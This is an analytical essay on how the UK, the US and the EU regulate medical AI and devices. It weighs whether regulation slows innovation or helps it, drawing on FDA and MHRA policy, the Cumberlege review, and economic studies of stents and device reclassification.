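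British free-market think tanks have mostly argued about medical devices in general. After the Brexit vote, the Adam Smith Institute's *Medical monoliths can be smashed after Brexit* accused regulators of slowing innovation. It gave the example of apps that magnify text for people with poor sight, which the MHRA classed as medical devices. In the Institute of Economic Affairs' *CE mark recognition a win for British consumers and economy*, Shanker Singham welcomed the UK's decision to keep accepting products approved under EU rules, partly because it makes regulators compete. That competition could reward either the most efficient regulator or the least demanding one.

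Industry also favours accepting foreign approvals, but this would help new AI less than established products. The MHRA plans to focus its own approval route on first-to-market products, and it lists AI among them.

Paragon has published more about medical AI than either British think tank, and its proposals are milder than its reputation might suggest. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman and Pencina (2025) treat delayed access to lifesaving devices and needless compliance costs as hazards comparable to unpredictable AI. But they describe the FDA's review before sale as "still necessary" and propose adding to it. Devices that could do serious harm and whose outputs might change over time would be retested periodically or monitored in use, and hospitals would pool the results.

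Participation would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join because device failures expose them to lawsuits and damage their reputations. This may work for companies that are confident in their products, but companies that suspect their products are getting worse have a reason to stay out, even though those products most need monitoring.

### The American loosening of January 2026

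On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. A 2016 law exempts some of this software from device regulation, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria for exemption. Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the change, said it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Latham & Watkins' *FDA Issues Updated Guidance Loosening Regulatory Approach to Certain Digital Health Tools* reports that he also described it as a way to "get out of the way as a regulator".

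The FDA's 2022 guidance counted a program as a device if it gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against such a program if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other criteria. The FDA also dropped its statement that software for time-critical decisions is a device. The National Law Review notes that a year earlier the agency had firmly defended some of the positions it has relaxed.

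The new policy depends heavily on the term "clinically appropriate", which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out the guidance does not define. In practice, makers will be the first to judge whether their own products qualify. The FDA also issued the guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for changes of this size.

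Covington does not regard the guidance as a fundamental deregulatory shift, because it keeps many existing policies. Software that analyses medical images remains a device by law, for example, so the fracture program would still need FDA review.

Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) welcomes the change, along with a similar one for low-risk wellness gadgets. It cites an estimate that widespread use of AI could save 5–10% of American health spending, or $200–360 billion a year. But the estimate does not show how much of that saving FDA rules were preventing.

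The loosening hasn't made American rules simpler overall, either. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes federal deregulation conflicting with a growing body of state regulation. A company may now face fewer questions from the FDA but more from the states where its customers work.

### Where these critics and Cambridge agree

ABHI's claim that investment will follow a predictable route to market is consistent with ai@cam's argument. ABHI expects small companies to raise money more easily when investors can see how a product will reach paying customers. The CBI calls predictability and "institutional excellence" part of Britain's appeal to investors. techUK says reform will fail unless the MHRA has enough capacity to give consistent and timely guidance. On these points, the main industry bodies are asking for a better regulator, and their complaints about delay support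 the Cambridge argument more than they weaken it.

Reason and ai@cam disagree about what should happen when nobody yet knows whether a tool is safe. The default could be that the maker may sell it until somebody shows that it does harm, or that the maker must wait until it has shown that the tool is safe enough. Reason prefers the first default for low-risk products. ai@cam does not state a default, but it wants people to encounter systems that are already demonstrably "safe and effective", which is hard to reconcile with selling first and checking later. A country could have excellent institutions under either default, so the Cambridge argument cannot settle this disagreement.

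### When waiting prevents harm

The MHRA told a committee of the UK Parliament that it had been "on the back foot" over slow approvals, and that it had since cut its time for clinical trial decisions from 91 days to 41. Companies and ministers evidently complain about delay, so the theory that regulators fear only one kind of mistake is too simple for today's MHRA.

People harmed by a bad AI tool may also be nearly as hard to identify as people harmed by delay. If a program misses a fracture, the error can look like an ordinary human oversight. ABHI itself notes that software tends to do harm indirectly, through misleading outputs and too much trust in them, and seldom through one obvious failure. A regulator that approves such a tool may therefore never get the blame that is supposed to make it cautious.

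Whether a review is worth the wait therefore depends partly on how quickly anyone would notice a bad product without it. In an invented example, nine of ten new tools each prevent ten serious injuries a year, and the tenth causes 200 a year. A six-month review would catch the bad tool, but delaying the nine good ones would allow 45 injuries they could have prevented. Without the review, the bad tool would cause 45 injuries in about twelve weeks.

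The review does more harm than good if hospitals would spot the problem within a month, but it prevents far more injuries than it causes if they would take a year. The UK's limited records on self-declared products suggest that detection would often be slow, which is a reason to check tools that can do serious harm before they are sold.

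## The objection that patients bear the risk of faster access

Some people accept that dangerous tools need checking before sale, but worry that a regulator keen to help innovators will approve the tools too early. On this view, calling the choice between regulation and innovation a false one lets officials avoid saying how much risk patients should take.

The objection is that a tool that reaches patients sooner has less evidence behind it, and patients suffer if it turns out to be bad, while companies and ministers get much of the credit for speed. On this view, the officials who set the pace will tend to go too fast because they hear more from companies and ministers than from patients. None of the main patient bodies has made this argument in full against the Commission, but its parts are familiar from earlier medical scandals.

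### Less evidence at first use

Suppose a company tests a program on 300 patients and sees no serious failures. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, because a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit (with 95% confidence) at three divided by the number of patients tested. After 3,000 patients without a failure, the upper limit falls to 1 in 1,000. If the NHS then uses the program on 100,000 people a year, the small study is compatible with up to 1,000 serious failures a year, and the large one with up to 100.

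Patients can get faster access without smaller studies. If hospitals stopped repeating each other's paperwork, the fracture program described earlier would reach patients sooner on the same evidence. The objection does not apply to changes of that kind.

The objection applies to staged authorisation, because supervised use would begin before a product had full approval. In its September press release, the MHRA said this would give UK patients "world-first access to promising new models". If British patients are the first to encounter a product, no other country's experience can reveal its faults beforehand.

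The MHRA and the regulatory news service MLex described the same proposal in opposite ways. The MHRA promised in its headline to "accelerate safe AI adoption", while MLex titled its article *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, since a product might reach its first hundred patients sooner but take longer to reach a hundred thousand.

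### Which patients are exposed

Denniston has pointed out that patients also suffer when a good tool arrives late, which weakens the claim that companies gain from speed while patients lose. But faster access may help some patients and harm others. For example, a skin cancer program could find more cancers overall while missing more of them in people with dark skin.

In the foreword the MHRA published with the final report, Denniston and Henrietta Hughes wrote that people want AI's impact considered "not only on some people, or on the majority, but on everyone". They asked readers to view every recommendation this way. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the bodies that regulate health professionals, had also urged the Commission to do more about the risk that AI will worsen health inequalities, in its *Response to the call for evidence by the National Commission* (2026).

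Taken literally, this standard would be hard to meet for small groups of patients. If a group makes up 3% of patients, a study of 3,000 people will include about 90 of its members. Even with no serious failures among those 90, the true rate for the group could be as high as 1 in 30. To lower that upper limit to 1 in 1,000, the company would have to test 3,000 members of the group without a serious failure, either by recruiting them specially or by waiting until it had enough. Hospitals could shorten the wait by pooling their data, but some conflict between speed and fairness would remain.

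Patients in early use may also have less protection than patients in a trial. Someone who joins a clinical trial normally gives consent, and an ethics committee has reviewed the plan. What protection patients are owed is less clear when a hospital collects evidence on a partly authorised tool while using it in ordinary care. The Health Research Authority's *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) supports the Commission's report, but notes that the authority had asked for greater clarity about when AI-related activities count as research. Whether an activity counts as research could determine whether patients have a real chance to refuse.

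### What the phrase "false dichotomy" can hide

ai@cam does not promise faster approvals, and it wants redress and accountability for patients. But it does not discuss how much evidence a tool should have before its first use. A perfectly honest and competent regulator would still have to choose between the study of 300 people and the study of 3,000. Good institutions can make both options cheaper and quicker, but they cannot make the smaller study as informative as the larger one.

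There is therefore still a trade-off between faster access and patient safety, as the objection holds. This does not refute the Cambridge argument, which is only that innovation usually needs trustworthy institutions. But officials may mistake the slogan for an answer to questions it does not address. A regulator could guard against this by publishing, for each product it admits early, how many patients will be exposed, what failure rate would end the trial period and who has the authority to end it.

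### A regulator asked to promote growth

Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires certain regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". This "growth duty" took effect in 2017 and covers the MHRA's regulatory work. It directs regulators to act only when needed and proportionately. It does not apply to the Commission, which was not a regulator, or to hospitals choosing software.

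The growth duty requires the MHRA only to "have regard to" growth, so it must consider growth but need not maximise it. Under the official guidance, regulators should not pursue growth at the expense of necessary protections. When ministers write new device rules, the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 also requires their overarching objective to be safeguarding public health. They have to consider whether the UK looks like a good place to develop devices, but only in deciding whether the rules would serve that objective.

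A regulator can obey all of this and still lean towards speed. For example, MHRA officials might have to decide whether supervised use of a new tool should last six months or twelve. If both are defensible, they could choose six months every time without breaking a rule. The company might say that twelve months would exhaust its funding, and ministers might want the UK to be first. Nobody would represent the patients whom a longer period would protect, because nobody knows who they are.

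Ministers have been open about wanting speed. Smyth (2025), a health minister, presented the "fastest and safest place" ambition to the House of Commons when announcing the Commission. The MHRA includes in the Commission's mission a "globally competitive regulatory environment that attracts investment". However, the MHRA's minutes of the Commission's first meeting record that commissioners recognised patient safety as "paramount". If safety is paramount, it should take priority whenever it conflicts with competitiveness, but this principle is too general to settle how long the trial period should be.

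People were arguing over the MHRA's attitude before the Commission existed. In a 2022 lecture June Raine, then its chief executive, said the pandemic had turned the agency from a "watchdog" into an "enabler". Critics took this as an admission, and in 2024 the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Pandemic Response and Recovery, an informal group of MPs and peers critical of much Covid policy, cited the change in a complaint to the Commons health committee about the MHRA's safety record. *From FDA to MHRA*, a 2022 *BMJ* article by Maryanne Demasi, had reported that industry fees supplied 86% of the agency's funding.

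None of this proves that the MHRA has approved things it should have rejected. An agency that advises companies early may get better evidence from them, and somebody has to pay for its work. But Tallon, Raine's successor, has also described regulation as an enabler, and patients can't tell from that word when the agency would reject a product.

This worry seems to contradict Peltzman's followers, who think regulators are too cautious. Both could be right about different products, because officials have less to fear from harm that nobody notices, such as one extra missed cancer per thousand scans.

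### Companies and patients in the Commission's work

Technology companies played a large part in the Commission's work. The MHRA's March 2026 list names 31 organisations in the Technology Working Group. Most are companies, and the rest are mainly their trade bodies, investors and advisers. The companies include Heidi AI, which makes a note-taking tool, and Skin Analytics, which makes software for detecting skin cancer, so some members were advising on rules for their own products. techUK is not on the list, but says it engaged closely with Denniston and Tallon.

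The Health Systems Working Group, which Henrietta Hughes chaired, also had 31 organisations. Only one of them, the charity coalition National Voices, exists mainly to speak for patients. None of the four groups includes Healthwatch, the official patient champion in England, or the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in the NHS.

Companies are worth consulting because they know how their products change and fail. The Commission also gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, many of them patients, and published declarations of interest with its report. The declarations let readers look for conflicts, but they do not give patients an equal say. A patient who fills in a survey cannot argue over the wording of a recommendation, as a company that attends several meetings can.

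### What happened when the system failed before

The best British evidence for the objection is *First Do No Harm* (2020), the report of a government-commissioned review led by the Conservative peer Julia Cumberlege. It examined two medicines and one device. Primodos was a hormone pregnancy test that many families blame for birth defects. Sodium valproate is an epilepsy drug that can harm a baby in the womb, and for decades many women took it without a proper warning. Pelvic mesh, which surgeons used to treat incontinence and prolapse, left some women in severe, lasting pain.

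Cumberlege's team met hundreds of affected people and described the healthcare system as disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive. Doctors had often dismissed the women's complaints. Nobody had kept a complete record of the women given mesh, so it was impossible to work out how often it did harm. Cumberlege concluded that innovation without thorough testing beforehand and long-term monitoring afterwards is "quite simply, dangerous".

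A hospital can switch off a faulty AI program in an afternoon, while surgeons may be unable to remove mesh completely. But somebody has to notice the fault first. Mesh harmed women for years because the healthcare system was bad at noticing harm, and the thin records on self-declared AI products suggest a similar weakness. The review also gives some support to ai@cam's argument, since women would have been better off with institutions that listened to them and kept count of the harm.

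The government has since apologised, and the 2021 Act created the post of Patient Safety Commissioner, which Henrietta Hughes took up in 2022. New rules that took effect in June 2025 require device manufacturers in Great Britain to monitor their products more actively and report serious incidents within 15 days, down from 30.

The government rejected the recommendation to create an independent redress agency. In February 2024, Hughes recommended payments for people harmed by mesh and valproate, and a year later ministers had still not fully responded. This matters for AI because the Commission also wants patients to have access to redress, and the government has again promised only to work on it.

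The bodies that oversee safety may also lose some independence. Patient Safety Learning's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025) responds to Penny Dash's government-commissioned review of six organisations, including Healthwatch England, HSSIB and the Patient Safety Commissioner. Dash recommended that the MHRA host the Commissioner, that HSSIB join the hospital inspectorate and that the health department take over Healthwatch England's main functions, and ministers accepted. The MHRA would not necessarily control the Commissioner, but the post that Cumberlege proposed would sit inside an agency she had criticised.

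### How patient and safety bodies responded

None of the main patient and safety bodies appears to have criticised the Commission's report outright. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) welcomes the report, particularly its advice that manufacturers consider how people will actually use a device. The Professional Standards Authority's *PSA welcomes National AI Commission report* (2026) also supports it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) urges the government to act "without delay".

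This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the college, the Professional Standards Authority and the Health Research Authority had all contributed to the Commission's work. The MHRA's press release included nine supportive quotations from outside organisations, four of them from industry and none from a patient group. HSSIB's support is stronger evidence because HSSIB was not in the working groups.

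These bodies state most of their reservations as conditions. HSSIB wants patients to have easy ways to raise concerns and influence how AI is governed. Healthwatch Birmingham & Solihull (2026), a local branch of the patient champion, told the Commission that monitoring should include patients' feedback as well as safety incidents. Feedback would help with problems that incident forms don't capture, such as a patient who stops mentioning their drinking because a computer is taking notes.

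They most sharply criticise what is already happening in the NHS. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes research that began after patients told local branches that note-taking tools were putting errors in their medical records. HSSIB has opened an investigation into the same tools in hospitals. It says their use there is accelerating while the safety implications are "not fully understood". Helen Hughes, who runs the charity Patient Safety Learning (and is not the Commission's Henrietta Hughes), writes in *Patient safety is the missing piece in the AI conversation* (2026) that AI is arriving faster than the guidance and assurance around it. She also describes pilots that staff are "quietly running on their own initiative".

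The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, do not seem to have published full responses to the final report. The Institute was a member of Henrietta Hughes's working group. When an earlier commission, run by *The Times*, called the BMA a blocker of digital innovation, the BMA replied that patient safety and the security of health data had to come first, and that doctors are often left liable when these fail.

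### Replies to the objection

The Commission asked for stronger safeguards as well as faster access. HTN reports that the Commission wanted the MHRA to be able to fine manufacturers that break the rules, and wanted improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report suspected problems. It also thought some self-declared products might need an outside check before use, which would delay patients' access to them.

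Patients also face risks under the present rules. Many note-taking tools need no approval from the MHRA, so hasty approvals cannot explain the errors that worry Healthwatch. If a cautious regulator did not change which tools count as medical devices, it could delay the tools it oversees while patients relied on others that nobody had checked.

These are good replies to anyone who would rather keep the current system, but they depend on the protections being introduced. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the government's first steps. The first item with a date is only draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices, and the list gives no date for fines or redress. Staged authorisation has no date either, so ministers can still put the protections in place before the first partly tested product is used on a ward.

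## Does regulating medical devices slow innovation or help it?

Economists have tested both objections on real devices, mostly physical ones such as stents and contact lenses. Their work supports demanding good evidence for risky new devices and relaxing the rules for some old ones. Delays from queues and unclear requirements are harder to defend, because nobody learns anything about the product while companies wait.

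### How a check can create a market

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can collapse when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. His example was used cars. A buyer who cannot spot a bad car (a "lemon") will offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars still for sale falls, and buyers offer even less. Eventually there may be no sales at all, even though many owners have good cars and many buyers want one.

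Something similar could happen with medical AI. If half the tools on offer were each worth £100,000 to a hospital, after subtracting their price, and the other half each cost it £120,000 in wasted time and harm to patients, a tool chosen at random would lose the hospital £10,000 on average. A hospital that could not tell the tools apart would buy none, and the good ones would go unused.

Now a regulator starts testing every tool, and its test passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad. Out of 100 tools, 45 good ones and 10 bad ones pass. A tool that has passed is worth £60,000 on average, so hospitals start buying. The benefit averages £33,000 across all 100 tools tested, so the test is worth having if it costs less than that per tool. In this market, ai@cam is right that innovation needs a regulator.

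The result changes if most tools are good to begin with:

| Share of tools that are good | Benefit per tool without the test | Benefit per tool with the test | Most the test can cost per tool before it does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £0 (hospitals buy none) | £33,000 | £33,000 |
| 80% | £56,000 | £67,200 | £11,200 |
| 95% | £89,000 | £84,300 | Harmful even if free |

When 95% of tools are good, the test blocks so many good ones that hospitals would be better off without it. The test's accuracy also matters. If it passed 60% of good tools and 50% of bad ones, a tool that passed in the first market would be worth nothing on average, so hospitals would still have no reason to buy.

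Delay can also reverse the result. If each tool is useful for four years and testing uses up one of those years, hospitals lose a quarter of the benefit. In the market where 80% of tools are good, the benefit with the test falls to £50,400, below the £56,000 hospitals would gain without it. In the market where half are good, it falls to £24,750, but without the test hospitals would gain nothing.

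The Cambridge argument fits a market like the first, and the over-regulation objection fits one like the second. Which market is more realistic depends on how good the tools are, how accurate the test is, and how much money and time it takes. The example leaves out other ways a company could prove its tool's quality, such as a free trial or a private tester. On the other hand, it also leaves out that patients bear much of the harm from a bad tool, so a hospital might buy one it should have refused.

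### Approval as a source of information

In Akerlof's model, sellers know which cars are bad, but the maker of a new medical device may not know how good it is. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) shows mathematically that a regulator can still help when the maker doesn't know.

*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), an earlier working paper by the same authors, sets out the model. A firm has an estimate of its product's quality, and the regulator has a slightly worse one. The firm can run up to two experiments with public results before it submits the product or gives up. The regulator wants higher quality than the firm would insist on and can refuse approval.

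As an invented example, suppose a product has had 3 successes in 10 trials, giving an estimated quality of 0.30, and the regulator requires 0.32. The firm would sell the product as it is, but the regulator would refuse it, so the firm runs another trial. A success raises the estimate to 4 out of 11, or 0.36, and a failure lowers it to 0.27. Either way, doctors and patients know more than they would have without the regulator.

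In the model, users then buy more and switch more readily to better products, even if approval does little to improve the quality of what is on sale. The model formalises the Cambridge claim that good institutions lead to wider use, but it is theoretical and makes simplifying assumptions, including a single firm. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that they did not model all the costs of approval, so the result is not by itself a case for creating a regulator like the FDA.

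In this model, confidence comes from the regulator's powers to make firms run tests and to keep products off the market. The MHRA uses neither power before a self-declared Class I product goes on sale. If the model is right, registration gives a hospital little reason for confidence in such a product.

### Stents in Europe and America

Grennan and Town (2020) provide the most detailed test of these ideas in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. They studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed arteries in the heart, using data from 2004 to 2013. To sell a stent in the European Union, a company had to satisfy a private certifier that the stent was safe. The US FDA also required proof that it was effective, which often meant a large randomised trial.

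European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, against 11 in the United States, and they got the stents that reached both markets 10 months earlier. But they knew less about the stents they were using. Only 20% of the stents sold just in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved. The trials of the Europe-only stents were also much smaller, with an average of 280 patients against 1,313.

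Many stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers were still running trials for the FDA, so Grennan and Town could check whether European doctors changed their behaviour as those trials went on. Doctors used the stents in trials more over time, and their use became steadier, but neither happened with the other stents. Doctors had thought the stents in trials were better on average from the start, but they had been about equally unsure of both groups, so the most likely explanation is that they were learning from the trials. They learned almost nothing from everyday use, because nobody systematically linked stents to patient outcomes.

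Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate how much testing would be best for patients and manufacturers together. They found that trials 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required would have been best, raising the total benefit by roughly 4–6%. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. They also estimated that with no testing, the share of patients who received a stent after a scan of their heart arteries would have fallen from 24% to 12.5%. That drop is close to the collapse Akerlof described, although nobody has observed a stent market without testing, and Grennan and Town treat the figure as illustrative.

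The study is the best support from economics for the Cambridge argument, because more testing led doctors to use the devices more. It also counts against the usual argument that devices are over-regulated, because the extra evidence seems to have been worth the longer wait and much smaller choice of stents for American patients.

That conclusion depends on conditions that do not always hold. Grennan and Town assumed that a trial costs $1.6 million a month. In the version of their model where expensive trials deter firms from entering the market, extra testing brought no overall gain at five times that cost. The gain also nearly disappeared if the quality of new stents varied half as much, or if trials taught doctors a fifth as much.

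Europe also benefited from information from trials that the FDA required. When Grennan and Town accounted for this, their estimate of the gain from stricter European rules fell by more than half. Britain would not have such information for products that it was the first to allow onto the market.

Both regions checked safety, so the study cannot show what would happen if a country stopped doing so. It also looked only at stents that companies had already invented, so it would not detect whether strict rules discourage companies from starting work on a device at all, as Peltzman's followers believe.

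### The price of going first

Companies that bring out the first device of its kind seem to face a longer and more expensive approval process. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that pioneers spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in the FDA's approval process than the companies that followed them. She estimated the cost of such a delay at over 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, that early movers had an advantage.

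Stern found that approval times for medical devices had little to do with how novel the technology was. She separates uncertainty about how a product works from uncertainty about what an application should contain, and regulators can do much more about the second kind. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, a summary by Smith School of Business, says she suggested that timely guidance documents could reduce some of the uncertainty about applications. It also reports that approval delays make small companies less likely to be first with a new type of device.

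The longer wait for pioneering devices in Stern's data looks even worse beside the stent study, which implies that they should sometimes wait less time than their imitators. When Grennan and Town assumed that no stents were on sale yet, the best length of extra testing fell from 16 or 17 months to 7 or 8, because patients had more to gain from getting the first one.

Her finding supports the critics' complaint about delay, but the remedy is for the regulator to explain its requirements earlier. ABHI asks for the same thing when it says UK guidance on "significant" changes is too vague. The MHRA's promised guidance on updates to AI devices could therefore help, even if it doesn't change the standard of evidence.

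### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) provides better evidence for the over-regulation objection. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a lower risk class. Rogers compared what happened to these types with what happened to similar types that were not moved.

The FDA moved 12 of the device types he studied, including some soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Makers of devices in the American Class III generally need clinical evidence, while makers of Class II devices usually show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. After the change, patents and new device submissions rose by at least 140% relative to the comparison groups. The number of companies entering the industry for the first time rose by 600%, although from only one every ten years for each type of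 device.

Companies with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. This supports the claim that complicated rules protect established companies. Some of the early increase probably came from products companies had already developed or were already selling in Europe, but patents kept rising for years afterwards.

Rogers also studied simpler devices, such as ventilator tubing, that the FDA moved from Class II to Class I, where a company generally only has to register. The number of new companies filing patents rose by 72%. The price of medical procedures that used the devices fell by 32% when a language model matched devices to procedures, and by rather less when human coders did the matching.

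Safety improved after this second kind of change. Reports of patients going to hospital because of the devices fell by 61–71% relative to the comparison groups. Rogers attributes this to the threat of lawsuits, because manufacturers lost the partial defence that FDA clearance had given them and so had more reason to prevent injuries. Large companies improved the most, as one would expect if small ones can escape a big claim by going bankrupt. When the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that had no such defence to lose, safety did not improve.

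The evidence on the riskier devices is less reassuring. Rogers found no statistically significant rise in serious harm after devices moved from Class III to Class II, but his preferred comparison suggests a meaningful rise in hospitalisations. With only 12 types of device, the study could easily have missed a real increase. The FDA also chose devices it already had reason to think were fairly safe, so the results do not show what would happen if it relaxed the rules for a randomly chosen device.

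The effect of looser regulation on safety depended heavily on the technology's age. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II no longer makes it less safe once the type has been around for about 30 years, or about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. Most AI tools are far younger, and people are still discovering how they fail. On this evidence, it is too early to relax the rules for most of them, but the estimates are based on few devices and should not become legal thresholds.

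Britain also lacks some of what made the American change work. Rogers lists class actions and punitive damages among the reasons American manufacturers fear the courts, and both are much rarer in Britain. A patient would also have to discover that a program had contributed to a missed diagnosis before suing. Rogers suggests that small manufacturers could be required to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their safety. British ministers could consider this alongside the Commission's recommendations on redress.

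The study is hard to reconcile with the view that more checking before sale always helps innovation. It is easier to reconcile with what ai@cam wrote, because an institution could still make the companies pay for harm.

### Europe's stricter rules

The EU moved in the opposite direction with its Medical Device Regulation (MDR), adopted in 2017, which required more clinical evidence, put many existing products into higher risk classes and made manufacturers monitor devices more actively. Software with a diagnostic or therapeutic claim now usually falls into Class IIa or IIb, so its maker needs a certificate from a "notified body", the European equivalent of a British approved body. The EU has already taken a step that Britain's Commission thought might be necessary for some self-declared products.

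Companies found the new certificates slow to get. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2024 industry survey in which the whole process took 19–22 months on average. For large companies submitting technical documents, the median wait before the review began was 6 months. The review took 13.7 months, and issuing the certificate took about 4 more. The survey was voluntary and its figures do not add up exactly, but they suggest that much of the delay was administrative.

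Grennan and Town concluded that Europe's old rules were too lax and argued for longer trials, because each extra month in a stent trial gave doctors information they used. A month in a queue delays the product just as much without giving doctors any information, so their argument doesn't justify the MDR's waiting times.

The MDR raised the standard of evidence when there were too few notified bodies to assess devices, and countries interpreted the rules differently. Because companies faced stricter standards, uncertainty and a shortage of assessors at the same time, nobody can say with confidence how much of the damage each caused. A government that wanted the stricter standards could still have trained more assessors and published clearer guidance first.

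The evidence that the MDR has reduced innovation is weaker than the complaints suggest. Azamatov and colleagues rely on two sources for Europe. The first is an economic model of a hypothetical remedy, three extra years of patent-like protection for the riskiest devices. It estimates that this would increase development work aimed at the EU by about 13%, or total development by about 6% when the model also includes the United States. Nobody has compared these estimates with what companies actually spent. The second is a survey in which manufacturers said they increasingly launch new products outside the EU first, so European patients may get those products later even though companies are still inventing them.

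It is equally hard to show that the MDR has made patients safer. Use of the EU's public device database became mandatory only in May 2026. Azamatov and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say whether any gain in safety outweighs the loss of access to devices.

Research on software suggests that uncertainty about the rules and a lack of regulatory expertise can slow innovation, as can strict rules. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* found that not knowing how to meet the rules can keep companies, especially start-ups, out of the market, and that acquiring this knowledge costs money. In *Stuck in translation*, people working in digital health named both a lack of relevant regulation and the complexity of existing regulation as major obstacles. Large drug and device companies were wary of entering a field without clear rules, which is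 consistent with the Cambridge argument. This evidence consists of opinions and case reports, so it helps to explain how rules cause delay but cannot show how many products were lost.

### The attempt to repair them

In December 2025 the European Commission (the EU's executive) proposed changing the MDR and its companion law on laboratory tests. EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025) cites the Commission's estimate that the changes would save €3.3 billion a year. The existing rules had led to shortages and the withdrawal of critical devices, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), and the EU had already extended the transition periods several times.

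The proposal would end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates and relax the classification of some devices, as Trevino explains in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. It would ease the requirements for "well-established" technologies, which fits Rogers's finding that older devices need less checking in advance. Breakthrough devices would get a priority route, which could reduce the penalty Stern found for going first.

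The European Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, on the grounds that the main features of the law would stay the same. National governments broadly support the plan, but several worry about the combined effect of so many simplifications. Some also fear that lower fees for small manufacturers would leave notified bodies short of money. This is a serious concern because, according to the Commission, small and medium-sized companies make up around 90% of the industry. Lower fees would help start-ups pay for their assessments, but could lengthen the wait if notified bodies can no longer afford enough assessors.

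The EU has already passed a separate regulation that sets maximum times for each stage of an assessment. From February 2027 a notified body will have 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 to audit the company's quality system, 90 to review the technical documents and 20 to make a decision. The total is 260 days, though the body can pause the count a limited number of times. From 2028 it must also publish how long its assessments take and what they cost. Azamatov and colleagues point out that deadlines do not increase the number of assessors, but the published figures will replace the industry's own survey as the main evidence on delay.

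Manufacturers of AI devices have an extra problem, because the EU's AI Act also applies to their products. The European Commission wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but that plan failed. Manufacturers will have to comply with both the Act and the MDR, although the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk requirements for these devices until August 2028. The trade association MedTech Europe now sees the MDR revision as its main chance to change the need to comply with both laws.

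None of the proposed amendments is law yet. In June, the European Parliament planned to vote in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that it would vote in December. The outcome also matters in the UK because Northern Ireland follows EU device law and the rest of the country accepts many products with European certificates.

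### How far stents resemble software

Grennan and Town warn against carelessly applying their numbers to other products. They expect the numbers to apply best to other high-risk devices used by small groups of specialists who follow the research. A heart specialist choosing a stent fits that description better than a hospital manager choosing a triage program, or a GP choosing a note-taking tool. Less expert buyers are easier to mislead, so an independent check may be worth more for AI than it was for stents.

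Testing software can also be much cheaper. A company can run a program on 10,000 stored scans in days, without recruiting a single patient. In the stent model, cheaper trials increased the benefit of testing, and when doctors learned much faster from trials, the best wait was shorter. If the same holds for AI, regulators should ask for a lot of evidence but keep the wait short. But stored scans show only whether the program gives the right answer. Finding out whether doctors make better decisions with it requires a study in a working clinic, which takes longer.

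Software becomes outdated faster than a stent and keeps changing after approval, so delay is probably more harmful and approval less conclusive. But the biggest difference is in how well results from one hospital apply to others. Grennan and Town found that information about a stent was much the same everywhere, so a good trial in one place was useful to every hospital in the market. AI programs often perform differently from one hospital to another, so national approval cannot replace the local checks that ai@cam wants.

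## Does trustworthy regulation make patients and staff more willing to use AI?

In the stent study, European doctors used a device more as they learned about it from trials. ai@cam's claim is broader, covering patients and the public as well as specialists. It depends on good institutions making people more confident in medical AI, and on that confidence making them more willing to use it. Surveys support the first link fairly well. The second is weaker, because millions of people already put health questions to chatbots that no medical regulator has approved.

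### Who the Commission heard from

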